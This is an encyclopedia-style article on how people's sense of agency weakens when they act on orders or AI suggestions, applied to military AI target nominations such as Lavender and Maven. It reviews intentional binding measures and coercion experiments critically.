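# Reduced sense of agency when acting on commands or automated suggestions

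## The sense of agency and the question about AI target nominations

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action. Someone who flips a switch and sees the room brighten usually feels, without thinking about it, that they brightened the room. In experiments, this feeling reportedly weakens when people act on orders, and often when a machine makes part of the decision, even though they press keys much as before. These findings are relevant to AI target nominations, in which software used by several armed forces proposes a person, object or place as a target for a human to approve or reject. The human who approves a nomination may feel less ownership of the killing that follows, though whether that would matter is a separate question.

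The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in April 2024. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of his report, the system gave almost everyone in the territory a score from one to 100, and high scorers became potential targets. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was male, in an extract published by Longreads (2024). The sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account. The Israeli military, quoted in The Conversation, replied that analysts must examine targets independently.

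If the sources described the work accurately, software picked a man, an officer took twenty seconds to authorise the bombing, and an aircrew carried it out. Whose act does the strike feel like to the officer?

### What the sense of agency is, and what it is not

The officer may or may not have a feeling of agency, an immediate, unreflective sense that the strike was their own doing. If a colleague later asks who caused the man's death, the officer's answer is a judgement of agency. *The experience of agency* describes the feeling as an automatic registration that needs no concepts, and the judgement as a belief that draws on the feeling, context, background beliefs and social norms.

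People can judge that they caused something without feeling that they did. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants pressed a key to produce a tone, sharing the task with a hidden partner that was either a person or a computer. The experimenters looked for intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, which many researchers treat as a sign of the feeling of agency. Binding disappeared when the partner was a computer, even on trials where participants knew that they had caused the tone themselves. An officer could therefore sincerely answer "I did" without having a feeling of agency.

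Neither of them tracks real control very closely. Limerick and colleagues describe work by Sato and Yasuda, who gave people a false sense of agency over an event that someone or something else had produced by making the event match what they expected. Desantis and colleagues found that people felt less agency over their own actions when they believed another agent had caused them. How much agency an officer felt is therefore poor evidence of whether they could have stopped a bad strike.

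Felt responsibility is a person's own rating of how responsible they are, and it can be low when their moral or legal responsibility is high. *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?* sets out the common-sense view that people who know what they are doing are responsible to the degree that they can exercise choice and control. That test does not depend on how the action felt. *Owning what one did not make*, which concerns people who create works with AI, says that someone who selected, checked or approved a work may owe others reasons for it while feeling little ownership. The same seems true of someone who approves a strike. However, in *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, criminal responsibility also requires that the agent sense or report some sort of authorship over the action. "Some sort" of authorship is a weak requirement, and an officer who knowingly approves a target would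 presumably meet it.

### From nomination to strike

The officer's role varies from system to system. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for targeting, has the fullest public description. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps that soldiers practised with it: finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, prioritising the rest, assigning them to firing units, and firing.

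Software contributes to several of these. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that label possible targets in satellite or drone imagery and mark them with yellow boxes on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. The user can then select a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on a sensor feed. Probasco adds that a request to strike goes up the chain of command for approval. The "human in the loop" is therefore often several people, and confirming that a box contains a tank is a different act from deciding to destroy it.

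A 2020 exercise, described in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), had a shorter chain. A program scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the system itself sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The pace matters as much as the steps. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Probasco writes that Army leaders want firing units to be able to make a thousand decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. If a cell of twenty people, the size of the one that ran Maven in exercises, split that load evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral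 Brad Cooper as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That may well be true, but it leaves open how much deciding each person does. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign unclear.

### Orders, suggestions and automatic execution

Much of the experimental evidence on a reduced sense of agency comes from people who obeyed another person, whereas an officer who approves an AI's target nomination is acting on an automated suggestion.

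With an order, someone who has authority picks the action and the recipient carries it out. Refusing has consequences, and the person who gave the order can take some of the blame. With a suggestion, the machine picks the action but the human may refuse, and software can't punish a refusal or stand trial. With automatic execution, the machine both picks and acts, while the human watches and at most intervenes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves once operators had activated the automatic mode. Researchers use the term "level of automation" for how many steps of a task (detecting, deciding, implementing, executing) the machine performs.

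A result from one of these arrangements may not carry over to another. Experiments with orders could overstate how much a nomination reduces the officer's sense of agency, since a nomination is not a command. They could also understate it, because people can argue with a person who gives them an order. When a system executes automatically, the officer may not take any action that could produce a sense of agency.

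Real arrangements can also fall between a command and a suggestion. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a safety-critical task, gave participants six possible actions and a simulated, perfectly accurate AI. The AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. When only one was left, participants had nothing to choose, although no one had given them an order.

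Lavender, if the sources are right, mixed suggestions with orders in another way. The army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, according to the Longreads extract, so each suggestion had something like an order behind it. The officer's approval is also an instruction to others or, as in the 2020 exercise, to a machine. Giving that instruction could by itself weaken the officer's feeling of agency. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the outcomes of commands they give a computer. An officer might therefore feel detached from the strike even after choosing the target unaided.

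Newer software may further blur the line between human and machine decisions. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on large language models, which can plan their own steps towards a goal. Such an agent could choose which sensor to consult next, reconcile conflicting reports and judge when there is enough evidence to recommend a target, all before a human sees anything. Davidovic argues that initiative and interpretation then move from the human to the system. It is unclear how far armed forces have gone in using agents this way, but the argument applies even if an officer still approves each target, because that approval decides less than it did before.

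### Where the feeling comes from

Whether the choice of target should affect the officer's feeling at all depends on what produces the feeling, and the main theories disagree.

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts the sensations that should follow and compares them with those that arrive. A match, such as hearing the click you expected when you turned a knob, produces the sense of "I did that", and a mismatch weakens it.

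Taken strictly, the comparator model does not explain why an order or a suggestion should weaken the sense of agency. An officer who confirms a nomination presses the same key and sees the same response on the screen as one who found the target alone, so prediction and result match equally well. When the system acts automatically, however, there is no movement and so nothing to predict. Limerick and colleagues suggest that between these cases, people may predict the next sensory state less accurately as assistance increases, which would gradually worsen the match. They add that this needs further investigation. If the sense of agency does weaken when people follow orders, even though the movement stays the same, the comparator model cannot be the whole explanation.

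*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* argues that the sense of agency depends on whether the result matches the state the person wanted, and not on that comparison at all. If so, an officer who wants the target destroyed would feel like the author of the strike no matter who found the target, while a soldier who carries out an order against their own wishes would not feel like the author of the act.

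Other researchers study what happens before the movement. In *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*, Sidarus, Vuorre and colleagues (2017) varied how people selected their actions in a computer game to test whether choosing what to do contributes to the sense of agency before any outcome. In *From action intentions to action effects*, Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014) propose that easily selecting an action serves as an advance sign that it will succeed.

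I don't think the account supports the conclusion that people must lose this part of the feeling when a machine does the choosing.

A nomination that the officer readily agrees with also makes the choice easy, and on this account easier choices go with a stronger sense of agency. A nomination that clashes with the officer's own reading of the image should make the choice harder and the sense of agency weaker. An order could have either effect, depending on whether it makes the choice easier or harder.

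The cue integration account combines these sources. The brain has several clues to who caused an event, among them motor signals, the smoothness of the choice and knowledge of the situation, and it weights each by its reliability. In the standard mathematics for combining cues, the weight of cue *i* is

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

where σ_i² is the variance of the cue, a measure of how noisy it is. To take invented numbers, a motor cue with variance 1 and a situational cue with variance 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the motor cue becomes as noisy as the other, each gets 0.5. Chambon and colleagues cite studies that point this way: as outcomes became less predictable, people leaned more on inference after the fact.

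Of these accounts, cue integration gives the clearest reason to expect the officer's sense of agency to be reduced. The bomb falls far away and some time after the key press, so bodily sensations are poor evidence that the officer caused the strike. Most of the cues in the situation point to other causes: software found the man, superiors had approved the list, and an aircrew released the weapon. An explicit order would be another such cue. The account's weakness is that unless experimenters measure the reliability of each cue separately, they can choose weights afterwards that fit almost any result.

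### Agency over decisions

Part of the disagreement may be about the word. *The psychology of volition* points out that some authors use "agency" to refer to the decision to act, while others mean the feeling of authorship, the judgement of being in control, or the relation between an action and its effect. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes separating three levels. Outcome-level agency is the experience of causing an external effect. Action-level agency is the experience of starting and controlling a movement. Decision-level agency is the experience of forming an intention and committing to it, whether or not any movement follows. Kong argues that experimenters have studied the outcome level heavily and the decision level hardly at all.

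This separation is useful for the officer because Kong's questions, "Who pressed the button?" and "Who formed the intention?", can have different answers. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency but leave outcome-based measures unchanged. To test this, Kong proposes comparing choices that people generate themselves with choices they adopt after an "AI agent" has strongly suggested them.

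The proposal is conceptual, and the evidence behind it is indirect. Kong cites an experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues in which participants reported similar agency over a sound whether they believed that a movement or a thought had triggered it. This supports the idea that people can feel agency without moving, but triggering a sound with a thought is quite different from making a decision. Work by Kumar and Srinivasan, which Limerick and colleagues describe, is perhaps closer to decision-making. They found that when people had control at the level of the goal, control over the details of the movement made no difference to their sense of agency.

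The proposal also has a difficulty. Kong acknowledges that coercion can reduce intentional binding even when people carry out the action normally. An order therefore interferes with the decision but also affects a measure that concerns the outcome. It is not obvious why suggestions wouldn't affect that measure too. They may simply interfere less. But if Kong's prediction is right, an experiment that only measures how people experience the effects of a key press could find an officer's sense of agency intact and miss a loss of agency over the decision.

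## How the sense of agency is measured, and the dispute over intentional binding

Most researchers who study the feeling of agency ask participants to report when they pressed a key and when its effect occurred. They treat errors in these reports as a sign of how strongly participants felt that they caused the effect, though this method may miss a loss of agency over the decision. They avoid asking about agency directly because answering turns the feeling into a judgement. Someone asked how far they caused an electric shock will probably also think about blame and what the experimenter hopes to hear. Several research groups now argue that it is a mistake to infer agency from timing errors. If they are right, much of the evidence on orders and automation needs a different interpretation.

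### The clock method

The method comes from *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine participants watched an on-screen clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of 40 trials, they pressed a key whenever they liked and then reported where the hand had been when they pressed it. In another, they listened for a tone and reported where the hand had been when it sounded. These blocks served as a baseline, because everyone misreads the clock a little. On average, participants placed the key press 6 ms late and the tone 15 ms late.

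The experimenters then made each key press produce the tone 250 ms later. Participants still judged only one event per block. They now judged the press to be 21 ms late, which is 15 ms later than at baseline, and the tone to be 31 ms early, which is 46 ms earlier than at baseline. Intentional binding is the total shift of the two perceived times towards each other, here 15 + 46 = 61 ms.

To test whether an involuntary movement would have the same effect, the experimenters used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), applying a magnetic pulse to the brain's motor area to make the hand twitch. A tone again followed after 250 ms. This time participants perceived the two events as further apart, placing the twitch 27 ms earlier than at baseline and the tone 31 ms later. When the pulse was applied to a part of the brain that produces no movement, and participants timed the device's click instead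 of a twitch, the shifts were under 10 ms. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for binding intentional actions to their effects. Later researchers used the amount of binding as a measure of agency.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the set-up. In a second experiment with twelve new participants, when the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone shifted towards the press by 97 ms at a delay of 250 ms, 35 ms at 450 ms and 11 ms at 650 ms. When the experimenters mixed the delays at random, the shift at 250 ms was only 32 ms, and at the longer delays the tone moved slightly away from the press. Even with the same fixed delay of 250 ms, the tone shifted by 46 ms in one small group and 97 ms in the other.

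It would therefore be unwise to compare binding figures across set-ups as if they shared a common scale, though people have done so. Coyle (2013), in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, found binding of 43 ms when 19 participants pressed a button and 109 ms when they tapped their own arm. Coyle inferred that people feel significantly more agency when they use their skin as an input device. That may be true, but someone who taps their own arm feels the tap in two places, and this extra sensation could change the perceived timing without increasing their sense of agency.

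### Interval estimates

Experiments with orders mostly use interval estimates, because watching a clock is impractical when participants have something else to look at, such as a partner's hand twitching from a shock. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), participants could harm a partner for money, by choice or on command. On each trial, the participant pressed a key at a moment of her choosing, and a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 ms, in random order. She then wrote down how long the gap had seemed, using any number from 1 to 1,000 ms. Each condition had 20 trials at each delay.

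With this method, binding is the difference between the real gap and the reported one:

binding = real interval − estimated interval

The mean real interval was 500 ms. The mean estimate in the first experiment was 370 ms in the free-choice condition and 437 ms in the coercion condition, so

free choice: 500 − 370 = 130 ms

coercion: 500 − 437 = 63 ms

coercion effect: 130 − 63 = 67 ms

The real interval cancels out of the last line, since 437 − 370 also gives 67. The coercion effect is therefore how much longer the same gaps seemed, on average, when participants acted on orders. Interpreting this as a reduced feeling of agency requires a theory about why the gaps seemed longer.

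Zero compression does not correspond to zero agency, so the drop from 130 ms to 63 ms does not mean that orders halved the participants' sense of agency. People underestimate short gaps even when they have done nothing. In *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of ‘Intentional’ Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023), participants listened to two tones that were 450 ms apart on average and estimated the gap at 336 ms. The formula gives these listeners 114 ms of "binding", although they had performed no action. Some of the 130 ms and some of the 63 ms is presumably compression of this kind, so only the difference between the conditions could reflect agency.

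The difference has problems of its own. In the first experiment by Caspar and colleagues, the free-choice block always came before the coercion block, so any drift in people's estimates over the session would contribute to the 67 ms. People also use the scale from 1 to 1,000 differently, which makes it hard to compare one person or group with another. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, a study of cadets and civilian students, handles this by converting each estimate to a z-score:

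z = (estimate − participant's mean estimate) / standard deviation of that participant's estimates

After the conversion, a person who rarely writes a number above 300 can count as much as one who uses the whole scale. It removes differences in how people use numbers, but doesn't explain any difference that remains.

The two methods also respond to a longer delay in opposite directions, which two measures of the same quantity shouldn't do. Kong and colleagues point out that binding grows with the length of the interval when people estimate it and shrinks when they read a clock. One possible reason is that people's estimates drift towards the middle of the range they have recently experienced, so long gaps seem shorter and short gaps longer.

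Delay is also a problem in studying an officer who approves a strike. These experiments use gaps of less than a second between an action and its effect, whereas a bomb lands long after the key press. An experimenter would probably have to use an earlier effect, such as a beep that confirms the order, and then assume that the officer's experience of causing the beep is some guide to their experience of causing the strike.

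### Ratings and brain responses

Ratings are much simpler. After the second experiment by Caspar and colleagues, participants rated their responsibility in each condition from 0 ("not responsible at all") to 100 ("entirely responsible"). A single number recalled at the end of a session is a crude record of what someone felt during 60 key presses. More seriously, a person who has just hurt someone on orders has a reason to report little responsibility, since it makes them look better. Caspar and colleagues cite this kind of bias as a reason to use an implicit measure as well. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* adds that participants may give the answer they think the experimenter expects, and that reporting an experience may alter it.

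Caspar and colleagues asked participants about responsibility but described the answers as judgements of agency. A participant could consistently think "I caused the shock, but the experimenter is responsible for it." That participant could give a low responsibility rating without judging their own agency to be any lower.

Brain recordings don't depend on what people are willing to say. The auditory N1 is a dip in the voltage at the scalp about a tenth of a second after a sound begins, and a more negative value means a stronger response. Caspar and colleagues recorded it from 20 participants as they heard the tone that followed their key press. It averaged −10.7 microvolts under free choice and about −8 under coercion. The researchers concluded that the brain processes the outcomes of a person's actions less when the person acts on orders.

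Participants are unlikely to fake a smaller N1 to avoid blame. However, the N1 also increases when people pay attention to a sound, and someone who has just made a choice may listen more closely for the result. A smaller N1 could also indicate *more* agency, because much research finds that people respond less strongly to sounds they make themselves than to sounds from elsewhere. Caspar and colleagues found no such weakening and suggest, reasonably, that their tones came too late after the key press for it to occur. But this means that researchers must decide on other grounds whether a smaller or larger N1 indicates a loss of agency before they can use it as a measure.

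### Intention or causation?

Besides being intentional, a voluntary key press is more predictable than a twitch produced by TMS, because people know when they are about to press a key but not when a magnetic pulse will arrive. They also believe that their press causes the tone, but may not believe this about the twitch. Any of these differences could explain the original result.

Buehner (2012), in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, separated intention from causation. Participants had to press a button at the exact moment they expected a light to flash, which it did 500, 900 or 1,300 ms after a preceding event. In one condition, that event was another flash, which predicted the light but did not cause it. In another, participants pressed a button that triggered the light. In the third, a separate machine pressed the same button, and participants believed that a random number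 generator inside it decided when. (Buehner was in fact operating it with a hidden remote control.)

If binding depends on intention, only the participants' own presses should have made them expect the light early. In the first experiment, with 46 people, they responded 27 ms early after their own press, 36 ms early after the machine's, and 6 ms late after the signal. In the second, with 40 people, they responded 29, 45 and 11 ms early, in the same order. Response times after the two kinds of press differed reliably from those after the signal, but not from each other. Buehner also cites earlier work with Humphreys in which intentional actions that did not cause the later event produced no binding. On this evidence, intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for binding, and "causal binding" would be a better name. However, Buehner measured when people expected an event, which may not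 work in quite the same way as their memory of when it happened.

Why should a belief about causes alter the experience of time? Buehner's answer is that our sense of time is noisy, and causes usually come shortly before their effects. If you are confident that one event caused another, it is reasonable to shift your estimate of the gap towards what is normal for such pairs. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* puts this in mathematical form. When people judge that an action caused an outcome,

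t_O − t_A ≈ μ_AO

where t_A and t_O are the perceived times of the action and the outcome, and μ_AO is the gap they expect between them. Intention does not appear in the equation.

The model can also account for the finding that seemed to favour intention most. When a tone follows an involuntary twitch, people perceive the two as further apart than their baseline errors would predict. In the baseline blocks of Haggard and colleagues, where each event occurred alone, people placed the twitch 83 ms late, the key press 6 ms late and the tone 15 ms late. If these errors had stayed the same when the events occurred together, the 250 ms gap would have seemed to last 250 + 15 − 6 = 259 ms after a press, but only 250 + 15 − 83 = 182 ms after a twitch. The reported gaps come to 198 and 240 ms. A pull towards an expected gap of somewhat more than 200 ms would shorten the first and lengthen the second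 without any role for intention. The fit isn't perfect, because such a pull should not reverse which gap seems longer, but an average over nine people is too rough to show much about this discrepancy.

Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, tested a Bayesian causal inference model against people's timing reports. According to Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, the model accounted for many participants' estimates, but not all participants followed a single Bayesian strategy.

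### Making passive movements predictable

Other critics have focused on predictability. In 2019, Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort used the clock method to compare voluntary movements with involuntary ones whose timing participants could predict equally well. According to Kong and colleagues, the difference in binding disappeared, and Kirsch's team concluded that binding is unrelated to action intention. Kirsch and Kunde make a weaker claim in *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, saying that intention had a rather small effect in the studies that found one.

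Kong and colleagues (2024) extended the test to interval estimates. Their participants either pressed a key themselves, had an experimenter push their finger down on it, or perceived an external event that required no movement. In every condition, a cross disappeared from the screen shortly before the first event, so participants knew roughly when to expect it. The outcome was a tone in the first experiment and a light bulb in virtual reality in the second. Each experiment had 43 participants in the final analysis.

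With the tone, participants' estimates of the gap averaged 287 ms for their own presses, 303 ms for pushed presses and 336 ms for the external event. With the light bulb, the averages were 245, 238 and 274 ms. Estimates were about 30 to 50 ms shorter for either kind of movement than for the external event. Whether the participant had willed the movement made little difference, and with the light bulb the estimates were slightly longer for willed movements.

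Kong and colleagues assessed these differences with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A factor above 3 counts as substantial evidence for an effect, and one below a third as substantial evidence against it. When they compared willed and pushed movements, the factor was 0.15 with the light bulb, which is evidence against intentional binding, and 0.82 with the tone, which is not substantial evidence either way.

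I think the paper's title is somewhat stronger than these results justify. The experiments on coercion use tones, and the evidence with tones was inconclusive. The light bulb result depends on the expected size of the effect, which Kong and colleagues based on the largest binding in an earlier study, 122.5 ms. By their own check, the evidence would become inconclusive if the expected scale were less than about 57 ms. They also increased the sample of the first experiment after finding no difference among the first 24 people, and did not preregister the design. Their study makes a large effect of intention unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

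Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, preregistered a test that kept the voluntary movement but removed the sense of having caused anything. In the agency condition, participants pressed a key and a picture changed colour shortly afterwards. In the baseline condition, they also pressed a key before a colour change, but the picture had been changing colour throughout the trial and seemed likely to have done so anyway. Participants then reproduced the length of the gap between the key press and the colour change. They reported feeling responsible for the change only in the agency condition, yet binding did not differ between conditions. The same task had produced ordinary binding in a first experiment with 40 people, where the baseline involved no action, so the method could detect it.

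This result is also hard to explain on the causal account. If believing that one caused an event makes the interval before it seem shorter, binding should have been weaker in the baseline condition, where participants presumably did not think they had caused the colour change. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people compress the perceived time between any events that seem to belong together, for instance because they are parts of the same trial.

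### The defence of intentional binding

*Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) is the most direct reply to a virtual reality experiment by Suzuki and colleagues (2019). That experiment found that the perceived gap between a button press and a tone shrank equally whether people pressed the button themselves or watched a recorded virtual hand press it. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that participants' estimates had drifted towards the average and hidden a real difference. They therefore presented each delay in a separate block to reduce participants' uncertainty about it.

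The 26 participants' estimates averaged 271 ms for their own presses, 308 ms when the button moved by itself and 335 ms for the recorded hand. The Bayes factor comparing their own presses with the recorded hand was about 3,194, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. A second experiment, also with 26 participants, went back to a random order of delays and again found more compression for people's own presses. A third, which copied the original study more exactly, also failed to reproduce its result.

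These failures to replicate are serious for anyone who relies on the virtual-hand experiment, but they do not support Wiesing and Zimmermann's explanation. Wiesing and Zimmermann expected a random order to shrink the difference, perhaps enough to explain the original finding, yet the difference still appeared. Their own comparison also does not isolate intention, because people who press a button move their arm and feel it move, while people who watch a recorded hand sit still. Kong and colleagues found that movement shortens the gap even when someone else produces the movement, so the advantage of active pressing in these experiments may come from the movement.

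The choice of comparison probably explains much of the disagreement. Kong and colleagues cite a systematic review and meta-analysis by Tanaka and colleagues (2019), which found that the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. Binding is easy to find when researchers compare intentional action with listening to tones, but it shrinks or vanishes when they compare it with a predictable passive movement. As of 2026, according to Toida, nobody has refuted the compression itself, but researchers have had to reconsider whether it is specific to intentional action. This seems right to me, and Coyle's 2013 statement that a scientific consensus supported binding as a robust measure of agency would be hard to defend today.

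### What remains of the coercion effect

The critics' main objections do not apply directly to the comparison between free choice and coercion. In both conditions, the participant moves her own finger when she is ready, and the press causes the same tone, so a missing movement or causal link cannot explain why the gap between press and tone seems 67 ms longer under orders. An order adds an extra event to the trial, but *Only giving orders?*, a later paper from the same research group, reports longer estimates under coercion whether or not the orders were predictable, and concludes that the extra instruction cannot fully explain the difference.

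Caspar and colleagues also claim that people experience ordered actions somewhat like passive movements, but this claim has weaker support. It relies on a condition in which an experimenter pushed the participant's finger down at deliberately unpredictable moments, an arrangement that Kirsch's and Kong's groups criticise.

The 67 ms also has more than one possible explanation. On the causal account, the experimenter who gives the order may seem like a competing cause of the effect, which would weaken the perceived link between the effect and the key press. This would be close to a loss of agency, though a critic could fairly say that it concerns beliefs about causes rather than a feeling of control.

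Differences in attention could also explain the result. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a standard model of time estimation in which an internal pacemaker emits pulses and a counter adds them up. People who are busy with something else miss some of the pulses, so the interval seems shorter. Deciding whether to hurt someone for money is more absorbing than following an order. If participants were still preoccupied with their decision when the tone sounded, free choice would shorten their estimates even if their sense of agency were unchanged. Caspar and colleagues argue that attention to the harm cannot explain their result, because the effect did not depend on whether the participant delivered harm on a given trial. But participants also had to make a decision on the trials where they spared their partner, so the decision could have distracted them on those trials too.

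Binding also varies with the value of the outcome. In *It's Not My Fault*, it was weaker when people's actions led to losses of money than when they led to gains or neutral outcomes. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that binding was the same whether or not people could predict *which* effect their action would have, although such predictions are central to the comparator model of the sense of agency. Binding is therefore at best an indirect measure of the feeling of agency.

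### When the measures disagree

Binding and ratings should usually rise and fall together if both measure the sense of agency, but in many experiments they don't. They did in the second experiment by Caspar and colleagues, where orders reduced both binding and felt responsibility. But Gutzeit and colleagues changed the ratings without changing binding, and Suzuki and colleagues found equal binding for a person's own press and a recorded one, although people reported more agency over their own. Toida cites a 2019 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which a choice of actions altered the ratings but not binding. Toida also cites an earlier experiment by Barlas and Obhi in which having more options did increase binding.

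Even within a single experiment, the ranking of conditions can depend on the measure. Caspar and colleagues compared people who pressed a key on orders with people whose finger the experimenter pushed. Participants felt more responsible when they had obeyed an order, with average ratings of 35 against 18, but their interval estimates did not differ detectably. The N1 was smaller after ordered presses, at about −8 microvolts against −10. If all three measured agency, people who obeyed orders would have more of it than people whose finger was pushed according to the ratings, about the same amount according to the interval estimates, and less according to the N1.

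The usual explanation for disagreement between ratings and binding is that ratings capture the judgement of agency and binding captures the feeling, so the two need not agree. That may be true, but it is a weak general defence of binding. Caspar and colleagues treat the agreement between ratings and interval estimates as a cross-validation of their implicit measure. If agreement shows that binding is valid, and disagreement shows only that feelings differ from judgements, no comparison with ratings could show that binding fails to measure agency.

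If only the ratings fell, a researcher may conclude that people judged themselves less responsible, or were at least willing to say so. The feeling of agency may also have weakened without affecting binding. If only binding fell, the researcher can safely conclude only that the gap between action and outcome seemed longer. To call this a weaker feeling of agency, the researcher must rule out differences between the conditions in movement, predictability, attention and the value of the outcome. If both fell, the evidence for a real loss of agency is stronger but still not conclusive, because a wish to avoid blame could have lowered the ratings while a difference in attention reduced the binding.

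None of these measures was designed to show whether a *decision* feels like one's own. Toida discusses magicians' forcing, in which a performer steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator believes the choice is free. Experiments have confirmed that people can keep a sense of free choice and agency under these techniques. An officer who works from a machine's list of targets could likewise sincerely report that the choice was theirs, and the report would be poor evidence that the list had not steered it. Binding would not settle the question either. Toida calls the link between a person and their choice "authorship binding", but offers this as a theoretical idea, not a new implicit measure. For now, experimenters mostly have to ask people whether a decision felt like their own.

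## Experiments in which civilians harm someone on orders

The best-known evidence that orders weaken the sense of agency comes from two experiments by Caspar and colleagues, in which women could earn small payments by taking money from a partner or giving her an electric shock. Later experiments have also found this effect, but it was smaller. It is still unclear whether participants respond to an authority or only to having nothing to decide.

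### What the participants did

Sixty female students took part in the first experiment, in pairs who were not friends, relatives or classmates. One woman was the agent and the other the "victim", and they swapped roles halfway through. They sat face to face with a keyboard between them. In one group, the agent could press one key to take 5p from the victim or another to leave her money alone. In a smaller group, the harmful key earned the agent 5p and gave the victim a painful electric shock, which made her left hand twitch visibly.

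In the free-choice condition, the experimenter told the agent that the decision was entirely hers and looked away. In the coercion condition, the experimenter stood beside the agent, watched her and gave an order before each key press, either to harm the victim or to spare her. Each condition had 60 trials. The experimenters ordered harm on 30 of the coercion trials, but one of the two who ran the money group ordered it on 50. Two control conditions involved no orders, money or shocks. In the active control, the agent pressed the space bar whenever she liked. In the passive control, the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on it.

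In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an actor pretended to receive the shocks, and Milgram recorded how strong a shock people would give when ordered to. In the experiments by Caspar and colleagues, each woman both inflicted and received real but mild harm, and the researchers, unlike Milgram, measured how obeying felt to the participants.

The harm seems to have mattered to the participants. Agents who had been victims first gave more shocks if they had received more, and one pair in the money group became so hostile that the experimenter paid both women the same amount. When they could choose, agents took money on an average of 34 of the 60 trials and gave shocks on an average of 31.

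The coercion effect in this experiment was 67 ms, and Caspar and colleagues found no sign that it differed between money and shocks. The second experiment repeated the shock version and added the responsibility ratings and recordings of the N1, the brain's early response to the tone. Interval estimates averaged 366 ms under free choice and 424.5 ms under orders, a coercion effect of 58.5 ms.

| Condition in the second experiment | Felt responsibility (0 to 100) | N1 (microvolts) |
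|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 87 | −10.7 |
| Active control | 56 | −11.1 |
| Coercion | 35 | about −8 |
| Passive control | 18 | −10.0 |

The drop in felt responsibility from 87 to 35 is very large, but the ratings seem to reflect what was at stake as well as how much control people felt. In the active control condition, participants pressed a key freely with nothing at stake and gave an average rating of 56, although they controlled the tone just as fully as when they were choosing whether to shock someone.

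The N1 is also a doubtful measure of agency. It shrank by about 2.5 microvolts under orders but by only about 1 microvolt when the experimenter moved the participant's finger, a statistically significant difference. If the N1 tracked only agency, this would mean that losing the choice about shocks reduces agency more than losing control of one's own hand. That is possible, but differences in attention could produce the same pattern. According to *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, researchers have reported hardly any reliable correlations between the N1 and measures of agency.

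### Orders to spare the victim

The gap also seemed longer when the experimenter had ordered the agent to *spare* the victim, so these results don't show that people distance themselves specifically from the harm they do on orders. The coercion effect did not depend reliably on whether the agent did harm (p = 0.099 in the first experiment and above 0.5 in the second). Caspar and colleagues therefore attribute it to the general context of receiving orders. If they are right, a soldier ordered to repaint a fence should show the effect too, not only one ordered to open fire. Harm may still have a modest influence, given the p-value of 0.099, but these experiments give no positive reason to think that orders to kill would weaken the sense of agency more than other orders do.

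The claim that ordered actions feel somewhat like passive movements is based on finding no reliable difference between their interval estimates. But a real difference could have gone undetected, particularly with only 20 participants in the second experiment, and the responsibility ratings did differ.

It is uncertain whether the orders reduced binding. In the first experiment, interval estimates were reliably shorter under free choice than in the active control, so deciding whether to harm someone may have strengthened binding beyond its level for an ordinary key press. Part of the 67 ms difference would then be a gain under free choice rather than a loss under orders. The second experiment found no reliable difference between free choice and the active control, but this time the active control also offered a choice of two keys. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, which reports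 a later experiment, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a large coercion effect comes from weaker binding under orders or stronger binding under free choice.

### Losing a choice or obeying an authority

An order both removes a choice and comes from someone with authority, and either may explain why it weakens the sense of agency. If losing the choice is enough, software that narrows the options of an officer approving AI target nominations could have a similar effect. Experiments with orders are much less relevant to software if the effect requires a person in authority.

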